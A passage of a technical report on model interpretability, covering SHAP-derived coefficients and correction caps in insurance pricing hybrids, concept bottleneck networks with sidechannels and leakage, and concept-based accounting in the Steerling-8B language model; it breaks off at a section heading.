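An input's SHAP value is the change in the expected output when that input is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. In an invented example, a booster's output on the link scale averages 0 over all cars, −0.10 over new cars, +0.02 over petrol cars and −0.30 over new petrol cars.

| Order | Change when "new" joins | Change when "petrol" joins |
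|---|---|---|
| New, then petrol | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Petrol, then new | −0.32 | +0.02 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −0.21 | −0.09 |

The two SHAP values add up to −0.30, the booster's output for a new petrol car. The combination of new and petrol has its own effect, which SHAP splits equally between the two inputs. The value for "new" would therefore be different if the car ran on diesel.

Gawłowski and Wang turn these values into coefficients. The 61-year-old driver whose predicted claims fell by 62% has a two-year-old car, and the SHAP value for vehicle age is −0.588. Dividing −0.588 by 2 gives −0.294, and adding the GLM's coefficient of −0.060 gives a corrected coefficient of −0.354 per year of vehicle age. Repeating this for every input gives a complete list of coefficients for one customer.

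The list of coefficients accounts for a policy's price almost exactly. In the software guide from IFoA-ADSWP, the actuarial working party behind the package, multiplying each policy's inputs by its own coefficients reproduces the hybrid's predictions to within about one part in a million.

The division is impossible when the input is zero. Gawłowski and Wang's formula avoids this by adding a small constant to the input. The software instead leaves the coefficient at the GLM's value and moves the SHAP value to the intercept. It does the same for the reference level of a category, such as brand B1, which has no coefficient. A brand-new car, whose age is zero, can therefore get a large correction for its age while its vehicle-age coefficient stays the same. An inspector would have to look for that correction in the intercept, where the software combines it with any others it has moved there.

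Inputs close to zero cause a different problem. A SHAP value of −0.3 divided by an input of 0.01 gives a coefficient correction of −30, although the price changes no more than it would for any other SHAP value of −0.3. Vehicle age in whole years can't produce this, but many insurers rescale numerical inputs to have an average of zero, which puts many customers' values near zero.

The corrected coefficient also depends on where the input's scale starts. If a 20-year-old has a SHAP value of +0.20 for age, the correction is +0.01 per year of age. If the insurer records years since 18 instead, the correction is +0.10 per year. The price is the same in both cases, so readers can learn little from the size of a corrected coefficient until they multiply it by the input again.

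### A separate formula for every customer

A GLM has one list of coefficients, so anyone with the list can price a new customer. IBLM has a list for each combination of inputs, and the software has to run the trees to produce each one. It calculates the coefficients after the prediction, so they can't be used to make that prediction.

Treating one customer's list as a rule can give badly wrong predictions. Read this way, a coefficient of −0.354 means that each extra year of vehicle age cuts the 61-year-old's expected claims by 30%. With a ten-year-old car, the driver would then have 0.0066 expected claims a year, or about one every 150 years. The hybrid might predict something very different, because the older car would have its own SHAP values and coefficients. The list therefore fails both tests of simulatability, since a person can't reliably use it to predict the output for a new case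 or the effect of changing an input.

The same limit applies even when the local coefficients do make the prediction. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes TICL³, a system that fits one linear model to the whole dataset. For each new case, a large pretrained model picks up to 400 similar training cases, and TICL³ fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. The two sets of coefficients add up to a single linear score, so no separate method is needed to explain it. On ten test datasets, the local correction raised accuracy from 76.1% to 89.9%.

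Yet the coefficients don't show how the inputs affected the choice of similar cases, so an inspector who reads the final sum can see that the arithmetic is correct but not how its coefficients were determined. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that an input with a coefficient of zero can still influence the prediction, because changing it may change which similar cases are used, and so change the coefficients. A small change in a case can also change its explanation substantially.

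A list for one customer is still useful for explaining one decision after the fact. A lender could use SHAP values from both parts of a hybrid to find the main reasons for a refusal.

### Explanations change when the model is retrained

An insurer that retrains its correction every year may find that the explanations change even when the accuracy doesn't. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) measured this by retraining each model with different random seeds and comparing the lists of the five inputs that SHAP ranked highest. Overlap is the number of inputs in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists that share four of their five inputs score 4/6, or 0.67, and two that share three score 3/7, or 0.43.

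Boosted trees averaged 0.80 and random forests 0.76, while a neural network averaged only 0.38. The average between different types of model was 0.44, although their accuracies differed by less than four percentage points. The correlations between full rankings were much higher, from 0.83 to 0.98, but only because most of the 47 inputs barely mattered in any of the models.

This is mildly encouraging for IBLM's boosted trees and less so for the neural networks in CANNs. The evidence is indirect because neither the data nor the models come from insurance. It also covers average importance over a dataset, and explanations for individual customers may vary more.

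Explanations can disagree because of randomness in the explainer as well as retraining, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) distinguishes the two. The explainer often estimates SHAP values by comparing a case with a sample of background cases. For trees, an algorithm can calculate the values from the trees' structure without such a sample, which is one reason to prefer trees as the correction. The algorithm doesn't remove the variation from retraining, because retraining changes the model itself.

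A stable explanation can also be a poor summary of the model. *φ-Table* (2025) uses SHAP to choose five inputs and then fits a small linear table to a black box's output. On bike rental data, the table was a poor match for boosted trees, which predicted well, and a better match for a less accurate model. An inspector would need to know how closely such a table matches the model before relying on it.

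### Corrections that people can read

Another approach is to write the correction as a formula from the start. Rezaei and Krishnan (2026), in *From Residuals to Reasons*, give a language model the cases where an existing model makes its largest errors. The language model proposes what the existing model is missing, writes a formula for it, and revises the formula based on the remaining failures. After training, predictions need only arithmetic and a search for similar training cases, not the language model.

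One task was to predict how much protein a test-tube reaction yields. The inputs, scaled from 0 to 1, include the amounts of two chemicals, NAD and spermidine, and of folinic acid. The method added this correction to a linear model:

0.5 × NAD × spermidine + 0.5 × folinic acid ÷ (0.5 + folinic acid)

For a reaction with values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the formula gives 0.28 + 0.19 = 0.47. The system combines two such formulas, giving more weight to whichever was trained on cases similar to the new one. Here this formula has a weight of 0.28, so it adds about 0.13, and the other adds almost nothing. The prediction rises from 0.58 to 0.71, and the true yield was 0.72. An inspector needs the weights as well as the formulas, because the weights change from case to case.

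The corrections improved the original model on all nine benchmarks. In a test on synthetic data, where the language model could not have known the answer from its training, all eight formulas it kept contained both hidden terms and none used the irrelevant input. The share of variation explained rose from 37% to 91%, compared with 79% for boosted trees. However, each of the two synthetic tasks had only two runs.

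A readable formula can describe a calculation accurately and still come with a false explanation. When Rezaei and Krishnan shuffled the names of the chemicals, so that "NAD" might label the column for spermidine, the language model produced a biochemical explanation that was just as fluent but wrong. Two people without expert knowledge flagged 80 of 100 such corrections as implausible, so review would catch many of them but not all.

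The formulas also rarely helped outside the conditions that produced them. Rezaei and Krishnan applied formulas from one batch of experiments, unchanged, to other batches. In batches that used the same chemical recipe, the formulas improved the original model in 95.3% of comparisons. With a different recipe, they improved it in 2.7%. Two other kinds of correction also did worse on the new recipe, but the drop was smaller. An insurer's correction could similarly fit one country or year and make prices worse in the next. Reading the formula would not reveal this, so the insurer would still have to test it on new data.

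The method hasn't been tested on insurance claims, where luck accounts for most of the variation and the largest errors mostly come from customers who happened to have an accident. A language model that studied those cases might find many plausible patterns in noise. If the method did work, the insurer could add the new terms to the GLM, and the inspector would have one formula to read.

### Capping the correction

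IBLM's cap limits the booster's multiplier, the factor it applies to the GLM's prediction. The insurer chooses a limit p and replaces any multiplier below 1 − p with 1 − p, and any above 1 + p with 1 + p. It then divides every multiplier by the average of the clipped ones, so that the average correction is 1:

final multiplier = clipped multiplier ÷ average clipped multiplier

The formula in Gawłowski and Wang's appendix has ½ where the average should have 1/n, which looks like a slip. The invented example below uses p = 0.2 and five customers whose GLM price is €500.

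| Booster's multiplier | Price without cap | Clipped multiplier | Final multiplier | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | €190 | 0.80 | 0.83 | €417 |
| 0.70 | €350 | 0.80 | 0.83 | €417 |
| 0.95 | €475 | 0.95 | 0.99 | €495 |
| 1.05 | €525 | 1.05 | 1.09 | €547 |
| 1.90 | €950 | 1.20 | 1.25 | €625 |

Rescaling divides each clipped multiplier by their average, 0.96, which raises the last customer's surcharge from 20% to 25%, slightly above the stated limit. The average could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, so the final multiplier could be as low as 0.67 or as high as 1.5. An insurer that promises a 20% limit should either publish the rescaling constant or clip the multipliers again after rescaling. An average multiplier of 1 guarantees the right total premium only if the insurer weights the average by the GLM's predictions.

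The cap limits price cuts as well as surcharges only if p is below 1. At p = 1 the lower limit is zero, so the cap stops a price from more than doubling but allows any reduction. The default comparison plot in the software manual (Gawlowski and Beard, in *Interpretable Boosted Linear Models*) includes p = 1 and p = 4.

Unlike SHAP values, a cap guarantees a limit on the correction for every customer, including those unlike anyone in the training data. An inspector can check the cap by reading a few lines of code. Gawłowski and Wang suggest starting with a small p and raising it as people gain confidence in the correction.

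The cap gives this assurance but makes the hybrid less accurate. Before rescaling, a 20% cap would raise the 61-year-old's predicted claims from 0.111 to 0.235. The GLM predicted 0.294, so if the booster was right about this driver, the cap restores most of the GLM's error. The same happens with the new diesel cars in the earlier example. The GLM predicted 0.10 claims a year for them, but the true rate was 0.05. The capped hybrid would predict 0.08, which is still 60% too high.

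### What a cap leaves open

A cap limits how far each customer's price can move from the GLM price, but not the pattern of corrections across customers. Suppose two groups of equal size have a GLM price of €500, and the booster multiplies the first group's price by 1.2, to €600, and the second's by 0.8, to €400. Every price is within the limit and the average multiplier is 1, but the first group pays 50% more than the second for the same predicted risk under the GLM. With 10,000 customers in the first group, the surcharge totals €1 million a year.

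The difference might come from real claims, an error, or a stand-in for a characteristic that the insurer isn't allowed to use. The cap applies in the same way whatever the cause. An insurer could also limit the average multiplier within each group it wants to protect, but it would need data on who belongs to those groups.

A capped correction can also change decisions near a threshold. If an insurer refuses cover to anyone with more than 0.30 expected claims a year, a 20% cap lets the correction change the decision for anyone whose GLM prediction is between 0.25 and 0.375. A correction that changes the price only modestly can therefore determine whether a customer gets cover. Near the threshold, the insurer could use the GLM's decision alone or send the case to a person.

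### A verified controller in reserve

Control engineers have a related way to use software they can't fully verify. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor tracks the machine's state, such as its position and speed. Engineers work out in advance the set of states from which the simple controller can return the machine to safety. If the complex controller is about to take the machine outside that set, the monitor switches to the simple one.

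The safety argument depends on the monitor, the simple controller and the calculation of the safe set. As long as these work and the model of the machine is sound, the complex controller can be badly wrong without causing an accident.

A capped hybrid applies this idea with the GLM as the simple controller, though the comparison is imperfect. People can read a GLM and actuaries can validate it, but nobody has proved that its prices are safe, and for some customers they may be worse than the hybrid's. Pricing also has no equivalent of a safe set of physical states. A monitor can detect a machine drifting towards danger in time to act, whereas an insurer may learn that a price was wrong only after a year or more of claims.

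A closer copy of Simplex would use the hybrid's price when it is within 20% of the GLM's and otherwise use the GLM's price. This would create odd jumps. A multiplier of 1.20 would raise a €500 price to €600, while 1.21 would leave it at €500. Clipping avoids the jump, so it suits prices better. Switching makes more sense for yes-or-no decisions, particularly if large disagreements go to a human underwriter.

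### Building a GLM with a black box's help

The insurer can also use an opaque model during development and leave it out of the final price. Lindholm and Palmquist (2024), in *Black-box guided generalised linear model building with non-life pricing applications*, start with boosted trees. For each input, they calculate how the trees' average prediction changes as that input changes, and use this to group the input's values. They merge groups that don't improve predictions on held-out data. They then do the same for the five pairs of inputs with the strongest interactions. Finally, they fit an ordinary GLM to all the groups, with a penalty that removes coefficients of little use.

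The table compares the resulting GLMs with the boosted trees on held-out claims. A negative difference in deviance means that the GLM predicted better.

| Portfolio | Parameters in the GLM | Deviance compared with the trees | Correlation with the trees' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 15 | +0.11% | 100% |
| Belgium | 146 | −0.29% | 88% |
| Australia | 16 | −0.04% | 98% |
| France | 127 | +0.58% | 89% |

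The GLMs keep almost all of the trees' accuracy and do slightly better on two portfolios, though Lindholm and Palmquist say this may be partly chance. The result is less impressive for Norway and Australia, because a standard GLM without interactions also slightly beat the trees there. The trees could combine only two inputs at a time, which made them easier to match with a formula that includes pairs of inputs.

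The Belgian GLM predicts claims better than the trees, even though its predictions are only 88% correlated with theirs. An older method designed to copy the trees reached a correlation of 98% but predicted slightly worse than they did, with a deviance 0.09% higher. A replacement can therefore predict well without closely matching the original model. The lower correlation also means that some customers would pay quite different prices under the new GLM than under the trees, and overall accuracy doesn't show which of them would benefit.

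An inspector can read every coefficient in the final model, which has no correction that could offset them. Reading all 146 takes effort, although only a few apply to any one customer. The method may also create awkward groups by combining values that aren't next to each other, such as the ages of very young and very old drivers. Lindholm and Palmquist left open how much the groups and coefficients would change if an insurer repeated the whole procedure on new data.

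### Neural networks with a chart for every effect

Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, keep neural networks but restrict what each one can do. Their Actuarial Neural Additive Model gives every input its own small network and adds up the outputs. Selected pairs of inputs also get networks:

log(expected claims) = constant + effect of each input + effect of each selected pair

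An inspector can't usefully follow the arithmetic inside the networks but doesn't need to, because a set of charts describes the whole model. Each network with one input can be plotted as a curve, and each network with two as a heatmap. The inspector can read each effect off its chart and add them up. The design also ensures that expected claims never fall as the bonus-malus score gets worse, and a penalty discourages jagged curves. Another penalty keeps the pair effects from absorbing the single-input effects, the problem that orthogonalisation addresses in hybrids.

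The final model for 163,212 Belgian motor policies has seven single-input charts and five heatmaps. The table gives each model's error on held-out policies, measured by how improbable the actual claims were under that model.

| Model | Error (× 100) |
|---|---|
| GLM | 38.03 |
| Boosted trees | 37.98 |
| Ordinary neural network | 37.95 |
| Actuarial Neural Additive Model | 37.88 |

The readable model did best, but the results in this table differ by at most 0.4% and come from a single split of the data, with no margins of error. The safer conclusion is that restricting the networks to single inputs and pairs lost no measurable accuracy on this portfolio. The model can't represent a pattern that needs three inputs at once, so it could do worse where such patterns matter.

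The charts can reveal doubtful effects that a correction would hide. One of the five pairs combines longitude with the car's age, and another combines longitude with the car's power. There may be a good reason for the effect of power to vary from west to east across Belgium, but an actuary who saw the heatmap could ask for that reason before using the effect to set a price. Laub and colleagues suggest that adding a fully flexible neural network on top might make future versions more accurate, but this would turn the model back into a hybrid with an opaque correction.

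### Should insurers remove the opaque part?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand, not black boxes with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some cases, and the person affected may not know which. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Laub and colleagues summarise her argument as saying that these models can be as accurate as black boxes when the data are well prepared and the inputs are meaningful, and that people can improve a model more easily when they can see its mistakes.

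The first part of this argument needs adjusting for hybrids like IBLM. SHAP values add up exactly to the correction, so the explanation is right about the total. But it doesn't contain a rule for other cases, and a different way of dividing the same total could be just as exact. The second part applies directly, because an insurer doesn't need an opaque correction if a better GLM would predict as well.

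The best reply to Rudin is that the loss of accuracy is sometimes real and customers bear part of it. If an insurer's model can't distinguish between two drivers with different risks, the insurer charges one too much and the other too little. Eisenberg and colleagues compared many models on four collections of general datasets. The explainable boosting machine, a readable model built from charts of single inputs and pairs of inputs, was on average 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, the pretrained model that TICL³ draws on. In motor insurance, the gap between GLMs and neural networks also grows with the amount of data. Someone who accepts this reply could still cap the correction, which would keep some of the extra accuracy and limit the damage from errors.

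That comparison doesn't fully answer Rudin, whose claim is about well-prepared data. The tests used fixed settings across hundreds of datasets, with at most 1,600 training cases each, and nobody spent weeks improving the readable models, as an actuary would with a tariff. In motor insurance, where people have done that work, the evidence favours Rudin. Guided GLMs came within 0.6% of boosted trees, and in the Canadian telematics study, readable driving features gave about four-fifths of the full hybrid's gain.

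Rudin has also proposed a milder rule that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. For a hybrid, the fair comparison would be with the best interpretable model the insurer can build, rather than with the GLM inside the hybrid. IBLM's 8.3% reduction in deviance would not meet that standard, because it was measured against a GLM with minimal preparation. The case for keeping a correction would be much stronger if it still clearly improved predictions over a guided GLM on later years of data.

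## What happens in neural networks that combine named concepts with a free channel?

A carefully built GLM can often replace an opaque correction in insurance because the inputs, such as a driver's age, already mean something to people. The inputs to an image classifier are pixels, and nobody can write a useful formula for "cat" in pixels. Researchers therefore train part of the network to recognise named concepts, and they often add an unlabelled path beside it. Networks trained only for accuracy tend to rely heavily on the unlabelled path, even when the named concepts contain all the information the task requires. A penalty during training can greatly reduce this reliance, sometimes with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the named concepts can carry unlabelled information too.

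### From whiskers to "cat"

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps. In an example from *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025), a neural network first estimates whether a photo shows whiskers and a tail, and a final step predicts "cat" from those two estimates alone. If the final step is a linear layer, it computes a weighted sum, as a GLM does, and its weights show how much each concept counts. The step from pixels to concepts stays opaque.

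*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, gave the design its name. In one of its examples, a network predicts the severity of arthritis from concepts such as bone spurs. A doctor who disagrees with the network about the bone spurs can correct that concept and get a new prediction. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

The main weakness is that the list of concepts may leave out something important. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, sorted small pictures of clothing into ten types using eight concepts, such as "clothes", "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts share the same concepts, as do sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. Someone who knew only which concepts applied to each picture could identify the other four types, but would have to guess among three for each of these six. They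 would get a third of those guesses right, for 60% overall. An ordinary neural network gets 93%.

Designers fill the gap with a sidechannel, a path that carries unlabelled numbers from the image to the final step. Kalampalikis and colleagues' network reached 92% with one. In some designs, the sidechannel produces a single score that the network adds to the readable score from the concepts, as an insurance hybrid adds its correction to the GLM. In others, it supplies a long list of numbers for each concept or determines which of several learned rules the network applies.

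### A readable step with unreadable inputs

Debot and Marra separate two properties that are easy to confuse. A network has functional interpretability if a person can follow how the final step combines its inputs. It has representation interpretability if the inputs that determine the prediction have a human meaning. This final step has only functional interpretability:

score for "cat" = 0 × whiskers + 0 × tail + 5 × unnamed neuron

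Anyone can check the arithmetic, but it explains nothing, because the unnamed neuron could be the output of a complete black-box cat detector.

Conversely, if the final step is a neural network that ignores its sidechannel, every input that matters has a name, but a person can't follow how the network combines them. Debot and Marra concentrate on representation interpretability because most designers have aimed only for a readable final step and high accuracy.

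### Running the network without its sidechannel

To measure reliance on the sidechannel, Debot and Marra run each network twice on the same images. In default mode it works as usual. In bottleneck mode they replace the sidechannel's output with a value that is the same for every image, so that only the concepts can make one prediction differ from another. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the level of agreement:

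SIS = share of images that get the same answer in both modes

An SIS of 100% means that removing the sidechannel never changes an answer. The paper's text describes the SIS as how often the prediction changes, but its formula counts how often the prediction stays the same. The decision disagreement rate for credit models measures nearly the same thing, but counts disagreements instead of agreements. Both can mislead when nearly every case gets the same answer.

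A test set gives only an estimate of the SIS. In Debot and Marra's example, a score of 60% on 1,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, which is too narrow. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the chance of an error of ε or more on n images at no more than 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% gives

ε = √(ln 40 ÷ 2n) = √(3.69 ÷ 2,000) = 0.043

The correct interval is therefore about 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of 2 points would take about 4,600 images.

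Debot and Marra tested five designs on two tasks. In the first, which uses 200,000 celebrity photos, the network judges whether a face is male, young or attractive from concepts such as blond hair and make-up, but these concepts aren't enough to determine the answer. In the second, the network sees two handwritten digits and predicts their sum. The concepts are the digits, so they contain everything the task requires.

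Networks trained only for accuracy had low scores on both tasks. The result for the digits is more surprising, because some of the designs used the sidechannel even though their final step was flexible enough to work out the sum from the concepts. Training for accuracy does not favor a named route over an unnamed one if both lead to the right answer.

The low scores may be partly due to the test itself. In networks trained without a penalty, Debot and Marra generally replaced the sidechannel's output with its average over the training images. The final step may never have received such an input during training and could respond to it oddly. Penalised networks learned their replacement value during training, so comparing the two kinds of network probably exaggerates the difference somewhat.

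### When the readable part is too simple

A sidechannel can also make up for a final step that can't combine the concepts properly. Debot and Marra show this with XOR, which is true when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear layer outputs yes when its weighted sum exceeds a cutoff, t. With neither concept present, the sum is 0 and the output should be no, so t can't be negative. Each concept alone should give a yes, so each weight must exceed t. The two weights together then exceed t as well, so the layer wrongly outputs yes when both concepts are present.

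The sidechannel can solve this with two unnamed neurons, one that detects "the first concept without the second" and one that detects the reverse. The linear layer only adds their outputs. All the information comes from the named concepts, but the opaque part computes how they interact. The correction did the same in the invented insurance portfolio of new and old petrol and diesel cars.

The digit task contains the same XOR problem. Debot and Marra's linear design has a separate yes-or-no output for every possible sum. The output for "the sum is 5" should be yes for 0 + 5 and 5 + 0, but no for 0 + 0 and 5 + 5. The simple designs were either accurate but completely dependent on the sidechannel, or independent of it but very inaccurate.

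Improving the readable part removed this dilemma. One of the designs predicts with logic rules, but it had failed to learn good ones for the digits. When Debot and Marra gave it rules taken from decision trees, it became almost perfectly accurate and hardly relied on the sidechannel. Even a linear layer could do the task if it chose the sum with the highest score instead of answering yes or no for each sum. It could score each possible sum s as s × (first digit + second digit) − s²/2, which is highest when s is the true sum. A low SIS can therefore mean that the concepts are incomplete, that the final step is too simple, or that training never discouraged the network from using the sidechannel.

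### Penalising the sidechannel

Debot and Marra's remedy is to penalize, during training, any difference between the probabilities the network predicts in its two modes. A larger penalty makes the network rely more on its concepts, and the designer chooses how much accuracy to give up in exchange. On the digit task, the designs with a flexible final step lost very little accuracy because they had never needed the sidechannel.

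The clearest comparison is between two classifiers that judge whether a face is young. Both have a linear final step.

| Training | Accuracy | Where the large weights are |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy only | 84.94% | Many on unnamed neurons |
| With the penalty | 84.75% | On named concepts, such as grey hair |

The two classifiers differ in accuracy by about two faces in a thousand, so an inspector could not tell from accuracy alone that one is much easier to explain than the other. The small difference supports Rudin's argument that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least for this task.

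The weights are an imperfect guide, however, because an input's effect also depends on how much its value varies. The concepts in this experiment are either 0 or 1, while an unnamed neuron can take a wide range of values, so a neuron with a small weight could still decide many cases if its value varies a lot. Comparing the two modes is a more direct test.

The penalty also made the networks respond more to corrected concepts. Two older methods that encourage a network to use its concepts raised the SIS on the celebrity photos less than the penalty did. Using the concepts more is a weaker goal than using the sidechannel less, because a network can use its concepts more and still depend on the sidechannel in close cases.

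### Measuring each channel's share

Kalampalikis and colleagues measure how much each channel contributes to good predictions. Their concept-channel importance (CCI) uses the same averaging as SHAP, but applies it to the whole test set and treats all the concepts together as one input and the whole sidechannel as the other.

Suppose that the concepts alone would reduce the prediction error by 1.0, the sidechannel alone by 1.6 and both together by 2.0. The concepts contribute 1.0 if they come first and 0.4 if they come second, an average of 0.7. The sidechannel contributes 1.6 or 1.0, an average of 1.3. The CCI is the concepts' share of the total:

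CCI = 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.3) = 0.35

Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend a CCI above 0.5. To reach that level, they use dropout, which switches off the entire sidechannel at random during training so that the network learns to predict without it. Higher dropout rates raised the CCI on every dataset, and networks trained with almost no dropout fell below 0.5. A rate of about 80% worked well as a default.

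The table shows the results for their main design. The last two columns give the accuracy lost when they shuffled one channel's values among the test images.

| Task | Concepts | CCI | Loss from shuffling concepts | Loss from shuffling sidechannel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, incomplete concepts | 8 | 0.80 | 59 points | 35 points |
| Clothing, with seasons added | 11 | 0.94 | 72 points | 3 points |
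| Bird species | 112 | 0.96 | 72 points | 1 point |
| Smiling faces | 7 | 0.92 | 30 points | 1 point |

The first row shows why a CCI above 0.5 is a weak guarantee. The network scores 0.80, yet its accuracy would fall from 92% to about 57% without a working sidechannel. The threshold only requires the concepts to contribute at least as much as the sidechannel. Kalampalikis and colleagues derive it from that requirement, not from a test of whether people can predict or check the network's decisions. With 80% dropout, a bird classifier still passed when it had only about a tenth of its 112 concepts.

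An inspector can learn more by checking which classes the network uses the sidechannel for. In the clothing task with eight concepts, the sidechannel's output varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts can't identify, but was nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts can identify. The concepts could therefore explain well why the network called something a dress but explain poorly why it called something a shirt.

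### How unlabelled information leaks through named concepts

Removing the sidechannel doesn't ensure that a network uses only the meaning of its concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues also trained an ordinary concept bottleneck on the clothing pictures, with the same eight concepts and no sidechannel. It reached 91% accuracy, although the true concepts allow only 60%.

A network gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, and the exact score can carry more information than a yes or no. It might score "tops" at 0.80 for T-shirts, 0.90 for pullovers and 0.99 for shirts. All three scores round to the correct answer, but the final step can use the differences to tell the garments apart. It could also use tiny differences in an irrelevant score, such as "shoes". Researchers call this leakage. Training the concept step and the final step together encourages it, because the network can improve its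 final answer by adjusting the scores without getting any concept wrong.

Correcting the concepts reveals leakage. As Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced more of the bottleneck's scores with correct values, its accuracy fell from 91% to about 60%, because the corrections erased the information hidden in the scores. They prevented the leak by fixing in advance which concepts each type of clothing may depend on, so that "T-shirt" depends only on the "tops" score. Accuracy without a sidechannel was then 57%, slightly below what the true concepts allow.

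Debot and Marra removed the decimals by rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before the final step. A rounded concept can still be misleading if the network bases it on the wrong evidence. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues investigated this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), using the field's standard test of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. Researchers usually give every photo of a species the same concept labels, even if the bird's legs or tail are out of view. A network that recognises the species can therefore match every concept label without looking at the relevant parts of the bird.

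Saralajew and colleagues predicted the species from the concepts people had marked in each photo and got at most 37.5% right, while published concept networks exceed 70%. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because only one person labelled each photo and a network may pick up finer detail than a yes-or-no label records, but the gap is still large enough to need an explanation.

In their most telling test, they blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. In a concept embedding model, a popular design that gives each concept a long list of numbers, this lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random area lowered it half as much. Blurring the relevant part also changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the network was using that part of the image even though the score an inspector would read barely changed.

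Saralajew and colleagues also built a network in which each concept score depends on one small patch of the photo, so they could see which patch it used. When they trained it with the usual species-wide labels, its scores for the body, wings and tail often depended on patches of the head, which is a good clue to the species. Labels made for each photo reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

In some designs, the concepts' names make no difference. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. Networks that computed both the concepts and the final answer with linear layers still classified over 85% of everyday images correctly. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so such a network can learn the best linear mapping from image features to answers, whatever its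 concepts are called. When Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step before the concepts, meaningless names lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a network without leakage has to give up accuracy, and it can't fully explain the right answer either. In a test on the bird photos with only 22 concepts, a strict bottleneck identified 48% of the birds, while a network with 500 additional unnamed neurons identified 73%.

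Training penalised this larger network for wrong answers it gave after all its concepts had been set to their true values. Its final step then gave the concepts much the same importance as the strict bottleneck did. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights were the same in both networks. Two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starts shared 4.5, while a network with 500 free neurons and no such penalty shared only 2.0 with the strict one.

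This is good evidence that a sidechannel can be added without displacing the concepts, but it doesn't show that the concepts explain the decisions. The accuracies alone imply that the two networks give different answers for at least a quarter of the birds. Five similar weights per species can't account for these differences, and small weights on 500 unnamed neurons can together have a large effect.

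The special training also leaves a problem when people correct only some of the concepts. For example, a network that usually misses the whiskers on foxes may learn to treat "tail but no whiskers" as a sign of a fox. A person who correctly adds the whiskers may then change the network's answer from "fox", which was right, to "cat". Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, looked for such cases in bird classifiers with 50 concepts and a sidechannel in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026).

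They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the special training, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. An additional penalty on harmful steps lowered this to 51.4% and hardly changed the accuracy. The harm was small, as the worst increase in prediction error averaged 0.0054 without the additional penalty and 0.0004 with it. These are averages over many photos, so a correction could do much more damage to a single prediction.

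One cause is that the sidechannel usually stays the same when a person corrects a concept, so the final step receives a combination that may never have appeared in training. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) propose a network that learns how the concepts and the unnamed variables vary together. If a person corrects "whiskers", the network also shifts the unnamed variables to values that usually accompany whiskers. They report that the network is more accurate than competing designs when concepts are missing, and that corrections still work. The person making the correction would still not know what the shifted variables represent.

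## How much of a language model do interpretable parts account for?

Researchers report that readable parts account for between 50% and almost 90% of a language model, but their figures measure different things. Guide Labs reports a share of its model's output scores. Anthropic reports how often a more readable substitute picks the same next word as the original model. OpenAI's researchers explain whole behaviours, but only on simple tasks they wrote themselves. None of these figures measures the share of answers that a person could predict or explain by reading those parts.

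A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and each layer changes them in turn. The last step turns the activity into a score for every token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for tokens that are more likely to come next.

### Steerling-8B's concept share

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, released Steerling-8B in February 2026. The model has about 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its concept module, which sits just before the last step and splits the activity into three parts:

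activity = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The 33,732 labelled concepts have names, such as a topic or a tone of voice, and training ties them to labels that a separate model assigned to passages of text. The 101,196 unlabelled concepts are patterns that the network learns without labels, and they are trained to reproduce whatever the labelled ones leave out. The third part, the remainder, plays the same role as a sidechannel in an image classifier. The last step is linear, so each token's score is the sum of the three parts' contributions.

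This split is exact because the module calculates the remainder by subtraction. It would be just as exact if the concepts were meaningless, since the remainder would then make up the difference. Madsen and colleagues therefore measure separately how much the concepts contribute to a token's score:

concept contribution = (|labelled| + |unlabelled|) ÷ (|labelled| + |unlabelled| + |remainder|)

The bars mean the sign of each contribution is ignored. The average share over predictions on held-out text was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a second stage and 89.3% after training to follow instructions.

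### What the share leaves out

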